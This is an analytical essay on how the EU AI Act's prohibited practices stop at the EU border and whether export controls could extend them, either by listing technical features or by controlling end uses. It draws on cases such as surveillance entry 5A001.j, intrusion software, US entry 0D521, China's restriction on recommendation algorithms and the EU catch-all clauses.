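# Prohibited AI practices and export controls: controlling capabilities or controlling uses

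## What the EU bans, and why the bans stop at the border

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Most systems carry few duties. Systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit and policing count as high-risk, and their makers will have to meet detailed requirements from December 2027. Article 5 bans outright a short list of practices in marketing, putting into service or using AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The list includes social scoring and software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils.

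Governments use export control, an older body of law, to decide what may leave their territory and who may receive it. It covers arms and dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on common lists of sensitive goods and technologies. The EU Dual-Use Regulation makes such lists binding in EU law, and the Export Administration Regulations serve a similar purpose in the United States.

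The AI Act and export controls leave a gap. An EU company may not sell an emotion-recognition system to a school in Lyon, but the AI Act does not stop it from selling the same system to a school outside the EU.

### The list in December 2026

Article 5(1) now has ten entries. In the amended text, which appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*, they ban:

- (a) manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where significant harm results or is likely
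- (b) exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, where significant harm results or is likely
- (ba) generating realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without consent
- (bb) generating child sexual abuse material
- (c) scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, where the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment
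- (d) predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
- (e) building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV
- (f) inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- (g) sorting people by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation
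- (h) identifying people remotely and in real time, by biometrics, in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

Eight of these have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus on AI added entries (ba) and (bb), which apply from 2 December 2026. This amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The European Commission announced the start date in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Guidelines for the two bans are still in draft, and the consultation on them ends on 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

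The new entries work differently from the older ones. A provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, breaks them if the system's intended purpose is to generate the material. It also breaks them if the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", with no significant technical modification needed, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, the organisation using the system, breaks them only by using it to generate the material. The European Parliament and Council added in a recital that providers remain free to develop the underlying technical capabilities. The second situation for providers is the closest Article 5 comes to a technical test, since an inspector could try to produce the material with the system. Even then, the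 capability makes the sale unlawful only if the safeguards are missing.

Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. The first review produced the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May. The Commission would propose a change only if a practice outside the list undermined EU values or fundamental rights and other EU law did not address it. Most member states in the relevant working group saw no need for amendments, largely because they had no experience to draw on, since the enforcement rules for Article 5 did not apply until 2 August 2026. A public consultation drew 547 responses, and slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans. That share may understate support for change, because the Commission counted people who skipped the question as content with the list.

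Commission staff also reviewed 3,791 incidents from the OECD's AI incident monitor, covering January 2024 to May 2025. They selected about 30% for closer study, and about two thirds of those (roughly 750) fell under Article 5 or came close enough to need checking. This is rough evidence because the monitor relies on press coverage from around the world and gives only short summaries. The review did find one clear gap. Entries (a) and (b) did not cover sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, because the systems that make them do not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The Commission flagged other matters for monitoring, including emotion recognition in migration control, which is high-risk but lawful. Neither of its two conditions concerns what EU companies sell elsewhere. The next review is due in 2026.

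### Why a sale abroad falls outside

Most of the entries forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service, and using it, but entry (h) forbids only the use. Each of these acts is tied to a place. The text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2024 defines "placing on the market" as first making a system available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of business, paid or free. It defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for its intended purpose, either straight to a deployer who will be its first user or "for own use in the Union".

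The AI Act does not cover export. If a company in Milan builds a prohibited system and sells it only to customers outside the EU, it has supplied nothing on the Union market, and its customers first use the system abroad. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place systems on the market or put them into service in the Union. This rules out the argument that "in the Union" in the definition of putting into service applies only to "own use", and that supply to a foreign deployer would therefore count. Having engineers in Milan does not bring the company under the Act either, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2, but the first paragraph is the same as in 2024, according to the version in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*.

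Other cross-border situations do fall within it.

| Situation | Provision | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU company sells only to customers outside the EU | none in Article 2(1) | No |
| Foreign company sells to a customer in the EU | Article 2(1)(a) | Yes |
| EU organisation uses a system that a foreign company hosts | Article 2(1)(b) | Yes |
| Foreign organisation runs a system abroad and the output is used in the EU | Article 2(1)(c) | Yes |
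| EU company tries its product on real pupils in the EU before exporting it | Article 2(8) | Probably: the development exclusion does not cover real-world testing |
| EU organisation runs a system at its own site abroad | Article 2(1)(b) | Arguable |
| Anyone markets or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Article 2(3) | No |

The output rule is meant to prevent circumvention. Its recital describes an EU company that hires a foreign contractor, sends it data lawfully collected in the EU, and gets the results back without the system entering the Union. But point (c) covers only providers and deployers based in a third country. Suppose the foreign contractor bought its system from our company in Milan. Read literally, the Act then applies to the contractor but not to the EU seller, though a court that gave weight to the rule's aim might decide otherwise.

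An organisation with a site abroad is a harder case. Point (b) covers deployers established or located in the Union and does not limit where they use the system, so a European university that ran emotion recognition on its overseas campus would seem to be covered. Article 1 points the other way, because it describes the Act's subject as the marketing, putting into service and use of AI systems in the Union. An EU company that hands over the software and leaves is outside the bans, but one that stays to run it under its own authority may not be.

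The bans stop at the EU's border because of the kind of law the Act is. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety law that safeguards a single European market for AI. Such law protects the people who encounter products on that market. But the recital that justifies Article 5 appeals to human dignity, equality and democracy, and a pupil outside the EU has as much dignity as one inside it. Proposals to extend the bans to exports start from this mismatch between the Act's scope and its justification for the bans.

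### How an export control works

Suppose a company in Munich wants to send a thermal camera to a buyer outside the EU. The company is the exporter, and the camera is the item, meaning the thing the export control applies to. Items can be goods, software or technology, which here means technical information such as drawings or know-how. The destination is the country where the camera will end up. The end user is whoever will operate it, who may not be the buyer if the buyer is a distributor. The end use is what that person will do with it, such as looking for heat leaking from houses or aiming a weapon at night.

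The exporter first compares the camera with a control list, which describes items by technical features such as sensor resolution. If the camera matches an entry, the exporter generally needs a licence before shipping. A licence is government permission for the export, and EU texts call it an authorisation. If the camera isn't listed, a catch-all control may still require a licence because of its end use, end user or destination, for example where the exporter knows that it is going into a missile programme. The authority then grants the licence, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The same process applies to software and technology, and sending them by email or putting them on a server for a foreign customer can be an export.

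An export licensing official has to decide before anyone has used the item, based on its specifications, the contract, the buyer's declarations, and what the government knows about the buyer. The AI Act instead bans practices, and no permit can make them lawful. Several of its bans also depend on facts that exist only once the system is running, such as how a government treats people with low scores.

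So a state that wanted to carry an Article 5 ban over into export law would have to change its form. It could either control the product, with a list entry that an engineer could check a system against, or control the transaction, requiring or refusing a licence because of who is buying and why. Controlling the product works only if prohibited systems differ technically from permitted ones. To control the transaction, the exporter or the authority would have to find out the purpose in advance and have some reason to believe it will stay the same.

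### Three hypothetical cases

Three invented exports help to test both options. In each, the seller is an EU company and the customer is outside the EU.

Case A is an emotion-recognition product for classrooms. Cameras film the pupils, and the software infers from their faces who is bored, anxious or attentive, then sends the teacher a report. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The product fits that definition, and entry (f) bans it in EU schools. The same software would be high-risk but lawful if an EU shop used it to measure how customers react to a display. The Act determines a product's intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a seller could move the product from one category towards the other by rewriting its sales material.

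Case B is a social scoring platform for a city government. It combines fines, unpaid bills, social media posts and complaints from neighbours into a score for every resident, and passes the scores to the offices that allocate housing and permits. Most of this is ordinary database software. The city's decision to refuse someone a flat over something unrelated or trivial would bring it under entry (c). The buyer is much easier to identify than in case A, where the product may reach hundreds of schools through a distributor. If a company in the EU later used the city's scores to vet applicants, the output rule could bring the city itself within the Act.

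Case C is a general-purpose model that reads images and text. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening chapter as amended, defines such a model as one of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can integrate into many different systems. The company sells access to the model over a network, and also supplies the model weights, the numbers learned in training, to customers who want to run it themselves. It has built neither an emotion reader nor a scoring platform, but a customer could still show the model a photograph of a classroom and ask which pupils look bored, or give it residents' files and ask for a ranking. Article 5 applies to AI systems, and a model becomes part of a system only when someone builds it into one. Here the customer does that, abroad and possibly long after the sale.

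## Control lists: defining an item by its technical features

Most of the entries an exporter of electronics or software has to check come from the Wassenaar Arrangement. Three smaller regimes supply the entries on nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological items. Wassenaar covers computers, telecommunications, sensors and software, so a multilateral entry for an AI system would most naturally start there.

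### From a proposal to a licence requirement

A member state that wants a new entry drafts it and proposes it to the Experts Group, where specialists from the member governments work on the wording. The Plenary, which usually meets in Vienna each December, then decides whether to adopt it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the Plenary decides by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop a proposal. The Arrangement is a political commitment, not a treaty. An agreed entry binds no company until a government writes it into its own law, and each government still decides its own licence applications.

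In the EU, the Commission adds the entry to Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, a list of more than 1,800 items, by delegated act. The Commission adopts the act alone, but the Parliament or the Council can block it during a two-month scrutiny period. Once the entry takes effect, exporters in all 27 member states must follow it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds the entry to the Commerce Control List by publishing a rule. Each US entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and the EU uses largely the same codes. In 5A001, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the A for equipment. Software entries have a D instead of the A, and technology entries have an E.

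Regulators also remove entries from the list. BIS (2023) removed fluorinated silicone fluids after market research showed that countries outside Wassenaar had developed or obtained the know-how to make them. The fluids became EAR99, the US label for items that the regulations cover but the control list does not name. Controlling an item achieves little if buyers can easily get it elsewhere, even if the item is dangerous.

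### Consensus since 2022

Russia and Ukraine are both members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists. Members still agreed on some changes. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights. These changes concern familiar goods, and consensus has been hardest to reach on new technologies.

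The veto gave the EU a legal problem, because Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets the Commission amend Annex I only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes or under treaties. If Russia blocks a proposal, there is no regime decision to copy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) describes a way around this. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. The Commission treated those commitments as sufficient, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the controls. The argument is a little strained, since Cyprus is in the EU but not in Wassenaar and so cannot accept commitments as a Wassenaar member.

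The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. According to *EU updates dual-use control list*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it was the first to include items that the regimes had not agreed on. These items, which include quantum computers, have codes in a new "500" series. The Commission used the same route for the latest update, Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The update extended the 500-series entries for electronic components and chipmaking equipment, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by the software vendor AEB. The Commission's power to make these changes ran for five years from September 2021, and its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) argued for extending it by another five.

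The EU can now list an item over Russia's objection, but all 27 governments have to agree. According to SIPRI, states had already proposed and discussed the items within Wassenaar. Wassenaar's stated aim is to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and dual-use goods, and emotion recognition in classrooms has little to do with that. To list it, the Commission would probably need a wider legal basis than Article 17 now gives.

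### What an entry is made of

An entry usually starts with a type of product and what it does, such as a laser of a certain kind or equipment that encrypts data, and then gives a numerical threshold if the drafters can find one. For ordinary symmetric encryption, where the same key locks and unlocks the data, the threshold is a key longer than 56 bits. An engineer can quickly check that against a data sheet. But thresholds become outdated. Phones and web browsers now routinely use keys of 128 bits or more, so the threshold no longer separates sensitive products from ordinary ones, and that distinction now depends mostly on exemptions. The short-lived US entry for model weights also relied on a number, the amount of computing used in training.

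When no numerical threshold separates the worrying versions of a product from the rest, drafters often use the phrase "specially designed". The Wassenaar lists use it throughout without defining it, so each state interprets it for itself. The United States has had a two-step definition since 2013. The first step covers an item whose development gave it the properties responsible for achieving the performance or function described in the entry. It also covers parts and software for use in or with a listed item. The second step excludes some of those parts and software, such as ordinary screws or a component that does the same job in an unlisted product already in production. It also excludes a component that the maker developed for general use, but only if documents from the time of development prove this. For surveillance products, the EU looks at the main purpose of the design.

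Whether this phrase applies to a product depends partly on the product's history, so an official who has only the finished software may not be able to classify it. The evidence then includes design documents and sales plans that the company itself wrote.

Exclusion notes then remove named products from an entry. Two general exemptions also apply across the lists. The first, in the Wassenaar and EU lists, covers software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that buyers can install without much help from the supplier. Encryption has its own version of this rule for mass-market products, and the United States gets a similar result through a licence exception. The second covers software in the public domain, which anyone may pass on without restriction even if copyright still applies. US law likewise leaves most published software outside the regulations. As a result, a company that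 needs a licence to sell a program to one foreign customer may need none to give it to the whole world. This is reasonable, because a government can't keep a foreign buyer from something that everyone can download. But it makes the exemption depend on how widely a program is available, regardless of how much harm it can do.

### Internet surveillance systems: entry 5A001.j

In 2011 journalists found that the French company Amesys had supplied Libya's government with equipment for monitoring internet traffic. France proposed a control, and the Wassenaar plenary of December 2013 adopted it as 5A001.j. The entry covers systems and equipment for surveillance of internet communications, and specially designed components for them. To fall under it, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

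- it works on a "carrier class" network, such as a country's internet backbone
- it analyses traffic at the application layer, meaning the level of the email or the chat message
- it extracts selected metadata and content, such as voice, video, messages and attachments
- it indexes what it has extracted
- its makers specially designed it to search by "hard selectors", which are personal details such as a name, email address or phone number
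- its makers also specially designed it to map the relationships of a person or group

A note excludes systems specially designed for marketing, or for managing the quality of the network or of the user's experience.

The entry uses the term "carrier class" instead of a numerical threshold, and the control text does not say how large a network must be to qualify. The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) partly clarify the entry's scope by explaining that the system must process data from an internet provider's core network. The entry therefore does not cover social networks or commercial search engines, which process data that users provide.

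A provider might buy a box that recognises video traffic and slows it down at busy times. The box analyses traffic in some depth, but it falls outside the entry because nobody designed it to look people up, and the note on network quality would exclude it anyway. A bank's system for monitoring its own staff network is also outside, because the network is not carrier class. The entry does cover a system that lets an interior ministry type in a phone number and see whom its owner writes to, across the whole country's traffic. But because the conditions are cumulative, a seller could leave out the relationship mapping and argue that the product no longer meets the definition. A marketing firm that profiles a provider's subscribers from their traffic may do much of the same analysis, and whether the marketing exclusion applies then depends on what the designers intended the system for.

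Even so, 5A001.j is one of the better attempts to describe a human rights risk in technical terms, because few people with innocent aims need to search traffic on a national internet backbone by name. A system's place in the network is therefore good evidence of its use. There was also a security argument for the control, since the Council's guidelines mention that such systems can strengthen military capabilities as well as repression. The social scoring platform in case B also links records to named people, but 5A001.j would not cover it because the platform draws on the city's own databases and on social media posts.

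A later entry for police monitoring software, 5D001.e, uses location in the same way. It covers software that analyses intercepted communications at the authority's monitoring centre, but not the systems that telecoms companies install in their own networks to comply with interception orders.

### Intrusion software

The same plenary adopted a second set of controls, which Britain had proposed. Researchers had linked FinFisher, spyware that a British-German group sold to governments, to attacks on Bahraini activists. Wassenaar defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either extract or modify data, or change a program's normal execution path so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

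The Wassenaar plenary agreed to control systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software (BIS, 2015). It did not control the intrusion software itself, for a practical reason. Spyware ends up on the victim's phone, and if the spyware were on the list, a victim who took the phone abroad might be exporting a controlled item. So might an analyst who sent a sample to an antivirus company in another country. A government customer buys the platform behind the spyware, which builds it for a particular target, sends it out and collects the results. A licensing authority can deal with both the seller and the buyer of that platform.

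Most of the trouble came from an exception the drafters made, which extended the controls to the technology required to develop intrusion software itself. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to take control. Explaining that exploit to the program's maker in another country could amount to exporting controlled technology. Under the public domain exemption, a researcher could publish the exploit for everyone, criminals included, without a licence, but might need one to tell only the company that could fix the flaw.

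EU exporters had to follow the new entries from the end of 2014, with little public argument. When BIS proposed the US version in May 2015, it suggested requiring a licence for every destination except Canada, with few exceptions. It received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Security researchers argued that the definition covered ordinary defensive work, since software that patches a running program or tests a network for weaknesses also changes how programs run. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Companies with staff in several countries feared that they would need a licence to discuss a flaw internally, and that getting one could take weeks while the flaw stayed unfixed. Human rights groups that had campaigned for spyware controls mostly wanted a narrower text, and few wanted to abandon the controls.

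BIS did not put its proposal into force. In 2016 the US government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate, with security researchers in its delegation. The plenary that December agreed on little, but the next one made three changes. It changed "operation" of and "communication with" intrusion software to "command and control", which is closer to what a spyware operator does. It excluded software that only delivers updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator. It also removed from the technology controls any exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", meaning reporting flaws to those who can fix them and sharing information needed to deal with an attack.

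BIS published a new US rule in October 2021, and after a postponement it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the plenary. Its licence exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets exporters send these items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover most sales to governments in countries that the United States treats as a security concern, or exporters who know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

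The critics were largely right about the 2013 text. Offensive and defensive tools do nearly the same thing, so no description of their functions could separate them. Wassenaar solved this by exempting activities according to their purpose, and the United States added tests for the user and the use. The entries are still on the lists, and they work better than they did because they now rely partly on the other method of export control, controlling uses.

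### Two attempts to list an AI function

In January 2020 the United States unilaterally listed a type of AI software. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521, which required a licence for every destination except Canada. It covered software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard kind of model for recognising images, to analyse satellite and similar imagery and point clouds (sets of points in three-dimensional space). The entry applied to such software only if it also did all four of the following: provide a graphical interface in which the user marks examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house; even out differences of scale, colour and rotation between the examples; train the network on them; and find the object in new images by matching rotational patterns.

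The description is very precise, perhaps because officials had a particular kind of product in mind. The law firm WSGR advised clients that the entry probably did not cover software missing one of the features, but probably did cover separate programs that together met the description. Neither a command-line tool with no graphical interface nor a trained network on its own would qualify. The mention of convolutional networks also became dated quickly, because within a year researchers showed that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, could match them at recognising images.

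The entry was temporary because it belonged to the 0Y521 series, which holds new items for one year while the government seeks a multilateral control. BIS can extend the period twice if it has made a proposal to the relevant regime, and any further extension needs a special finding by a senior official. The US government made its proposal to Wassenaar within the first year. But the Arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and it had too little time to discuss the proposal in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the entry to 6 January 2023. The plenary on 30 November 2022 was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). The US entry expired five weeks after that plenary closed.

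The entry still appears in the regulations, but under the rules of the series the software dropped off the control list on 6 January 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as it stood in June 2026, gives that as the date on which the software becomes EAR99, and it was last amended in January 2022. BIS does not seem to clear out old entries, since the same table still lists an epoxy that hides components from X-rays, with an expiry date in November 2016. Exporters of the software still have to follow the general US rules on users and uses.

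China took nearly the opposite approach. On 28 August 2020 its commerce and science ministries revised their catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. To the restricted technologies, which companies need government approval to export, they added speech recognition, other technology for interacting with AI, and technology for personalised information push services based on data analysis, which in practice means recommendation algorithms. Two weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, whose most valuable part was the recommendation algorithm. Within days of the revision, ByteDance said it would comply with the new rules.

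The entry is a single phrase, with no threshold, no "specially designed" qualifier and no list of features. Read literally, it could apply to the software that ranks products in an online shop. It stayed in the catalogue through the revisions of December 2023 and July 2025, and it has mattered in practice. When China and the United States reached a framework deal on TikTok in September 2025, Chinese officials said that the deal included licensing the algorithm and that the government would review the technology export under its laws. Beijing also requires exporters to register some goods beforehand. In October 2026 the commerce ministry announced that it would add 40 products, some of them in AI, to the list of these goods, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

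China's entry is the closest thing to a lasting control on an AI function, and it has lasted because it is vague. It has no technical details to go out of date, and it did not need the agreement of other states. But companies can't tell from the text what it covers and have to ask. That may suit a government that wants a say over a few large deals. It would suit the EU less, because thousands of exporters have to classify their own products and 27 national authorities have to reach the same answers. China also had a different purpose. It restricted recommendation technology to keep something valuable at home, and possible harm to people abroad played no visible part.

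## The EU's catch-all clauses

A product that matches no entry in Annex I may still need a licence. *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the current Dual-Use Regulation, has four clauses for unlisted items. They apply only to dual-use items, but most AI systems would qualify, because an item need only be usable for both civil and military purposes.

| Clause | Unlisted items | Uses or concerns | Who imposes the licence requirement |
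|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Any dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses in embargoed countries, parts for illegally exported arms | The national authority, sometimes after a notice from the exporter |
| Article 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression, serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law | The national authority, sometimes after a notice from the exporter |
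| Article 9 | Any dual-use item that a member state chooses | Public security, human rights | That member state |
| Article 10 | Items on another member state's published list | Public security, human rights | The exporter's own national authority |

Article 5 of this Regulation, the surveillance clause, has no legal connection with Article 5 of the AI Act, which contains the bans.

### Article 4 and the three triggers

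Before 2021, the Regulation's catch-all controls dealt only with weapons and military uses, and Article 4 continues them. Article 4 covers unlisted items for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them. It also covers parts for arms exported illegally from a member state, and military end uses in countries under an arms embargo by the EU, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe.

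"Military end use" covers only building an item into listed military goods or using it to develop, produce or maintain them. If the army of an embargoed country bought emotion-recognition software to screen its own recruits, Article 4 would probably not apply, because screening recruits is neither of these uses. Sanctions might still stop the sale. The EU has used them to restrict sales of certain surveillance equipment to Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela.

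The surveillance clause copies its procedure from Article 4. An exporter may need a licence in any of these situations:

- The national authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for one of the listed uses. In practice it sends a letter, according to van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues (2021), in *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry.
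- The exporter is aware that the item is intended for such a use. It must then notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence.
- The exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use, and its member state has passed a law that makes suspicion enough.

The authority can act on a possibility. The exporter's own duty starts only with awareness, unless its state has lowered the trigger to suspicion.

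### Where suspicion is enough

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), published on 8 May, lists the states that have lowered the trigger to suspicion. Sixteen have done so for the weapons uses in Article 4, but only ten for surveillance: Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden and part of Belgium (Flanders and Wallonia). Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg act on suspicion of a weapons use but not of repression. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Spain have not lowered either trigger.

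A Danish company needs a licence if it suspects its surveillance software will help a government track dissidents. But a Dutch company with the same suspicion about the same buyer has no duty to notify anyone until it becomes aware of the intended use or the Dutch authority writes to it. In 2020 Amnesty International published case studies of companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands that had exported facial recognition technology to Chinese agencies. Of those three countries, only Sweden now applies its controls on the basis of an exporter's suspicion.

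### How the surveillance clause came about

Amesys's sale to Libya was one of several such cases from the Arab Spring. In response, the Commission proposed in 2016 a catch-all control for surveillance technology linked to serious human rights violations, and an EU list that went beyond Wassenaar's. The list would have begun with police monitoring centres and systems that store call records. Germany had put both on its national control list the year before.

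van Daalen and colleagues trace how the proposal shrank. Parliament largely supported it and wanted the catch-all control to cover any human rights violation, serious or not. Several governments objected to departing from the Wassenaar lists. Industry groups said that a separate EU list would drive technology companies abroad, and that companies could not carry out human rights assessments for everyday exports. The final text dropped the list, and kept both the catch-all control and the word "serious".

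The Council widened the clause by replacing "intrusion" with "surveillance" in the Commission's definition, and the negotiators kept that wording. The original definition had centred on "covert intrusion" into information systems, which in effect meant hacking tools. Software that analyses pictures from the customer's own cameras does not break into anything, so it would have had little chance of meeting that definition.

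### Is the product a cyber-surveillance item?

The Regulation defines a cyber-surveillance item as a dual-use item specially designed to enable covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. The definition is unusual in export control because it contains no measurable technical features.

The Regulation required guidelines to help exporters. The Council of the European Union approved them on 15 October 2024, and the European Commission issued them as *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2024/2659* (2024). The guidelines do not bind exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*, but they are the best available evidence of how authorities will read the clause.

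Under the guidelines, a product is "specially designed" for covert surveillance only if that was the main purpose of its development and design, though it may have other possible uses. This is stricter than the reading that van Daalen and colleagues recommended in 2021, which they took from a 1996 Wassenaar drafting guide. Under that guide, a specially designed object has "particular features to achieve some particular purpose". Suppose an ordinary staff-management program contains a hidden module that copies employees' private messages. The 1996 wording would probably cover the program, because the module is a particular feature for covert surveillance. Under the guidelines, the program probably falls outside because its main purpose is still staff management, unless the seller supplies the module separately.

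Surveillance is covert if the people affected cannot objectively expect it. The Council reasons that people who don't know about surveillance cannot avoid it or adjust their behaviour. Surveillance with visible equipment in a public place can also be covert in certain cases, notably where someone uses the data for purposes the people affected don't know about. Van Daalen and colleagues had argued for a broader test, which would ask whether a person knows if and how someone is using information about her to target her specifically. Many people who walk past a camera every day don't know this, even though they can see the camera.

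**Data from information systems.** Cameras that film people in public spaces, even at high resolution, fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items because they do not take data from an information or telecommunication system. Software that analyses the recordings may fall within it. The guidelines give the example of certain data analysis technologies in facial recognition systems, which process images stored in an information system. Cameras alone are not specially designed for covert surveillance and need other technology, such as AI, to serve that purpose, but the entire system "could potentially be a cyber-surveillance item". A company that sells the complete system is therefore more exposed to the controls than one that makes only the cameras.

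The guidelines discuss facial and emotion recognition together. These technologies have many other uses, such as checking someone's identity, and "would not automatically fall within the definition". They could fall within it if they can monitor or analyse stored video images, but the exporter still has to examine carefully whether the software is specially designed for covert surveillance. The passage does not mention software that reads a live feed and stores nothing, so the status of such software is less clear.

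SIPRI pointed out that many of the most worrying uses of biometric tools rely on footage from cameras that everyone can see, and that a tool for analysing such footage is hard to describe as specially designed for covert surveillance. The guidelines' point about diverted data only partly answers this objection. It explains how a customer can use visible cameras covertly, but the definition depends on what the makers designed the product to do.

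A recital of the Regulation says that items for purely commercial uses, such as billing, marketing, user satisfaction and network security, generally do not carry the risks that the clause addresses. The guidelines are firmer in one place, where they say that such items are not specially designed for covert surveillance and so fall outside the definition. Elsewhere they keep the word "generally" and say that sellers of network equipment should stay vigilant because people have misused it. An emotion-recognition product for measuring shoppers' reactions would fit the commercial exclusion well. If the seller later offered the same software to a police force, the exclusion would no longer help, but the seller could still argue that surveillance was never the main purpose of the design.

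The definition does fit some products on the AI Act's list. Van Daalen and colleagues mention software designed to scrape pictures of faces from the internet. Such software collects data from an information system, usually without the knowledge of the people in the pictures. Entry (e) of the list bans building facial recognition databases this way.

### Is the end use serious enough?

A cyber-surveillance item needs a licence under this clause only if it is or may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict).

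The Council took its explanation of these terms from the EU's rules on arms exports. Internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances, arbitrary detention and other major violations of fundamental freedoms. Whether a human rights violation is serious depends on its nature and consequences. Systematic or widespread violations usually qualify, and an isolated one can if it affects the victims severely enough. A finding by the UN, the EU or the Council of Europe is a significant factor but not required. The rights at stake include privacy, equal treatment, free expression and free elections, as well as physical safety. The guidelines also mention cases in which surveillance of activists or journalists leads to intimidation, detention or killings.

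SIPRI found the reliance on arms-export rules logical but incomplete. Those rules cover a buyer's general human rights record but not its past use of surveillance tools. A government with a moderate overall record might still have a history of spying on journalists.

### What the exporter must know, and who decides

To be aware, an exporter must have "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". The mere possibility of misuse is not enough, and neither is a theoretical risk that does not rest on the facts of the particular sale. But a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions, because awareness also requires it to take steps to find out about the risks. The guidelines recommend four such steps. Exporters should classify the product, consider how someone could misuse it, examine the buyer and any distributors, and plan how to prevent harm. They also list warning signs, which include:

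- marketing that mentions covert surveillance
- past misuse of a similar product
- an end user with an obvious relationship to a government that has a record of repression
- an end user that has exported surveillance items to countries where their use led to repression

A warning sign is a reason to investigate but does not amount to awareness. Suppose a buyer is a contractor for a security ministry with a bad record. The seller asks about the project and receives a plausible answer about traffic management. In the Netherlands the seller may have nothing to report, while in Italy the remaining doubt could be enough to require a licence. Companies that commented on the draft guidelines in 2023 asked for practical examples of this kind, but the final version has no case studies. SIPRI thought exporters' uncertainty was one likely reason the clause had been used only to a limited extent by late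 2024.

After an aware exporter notifies the national authority, the authority decides whether to require a licence. If it does, it must consider the application in light of the state's international commitments, its foreign and security policy (including human rights), the intended end use and the risk that the item will reach someone else. It can grant the licence, so even a sale that meets every condition of the test may go ahead lawfully.

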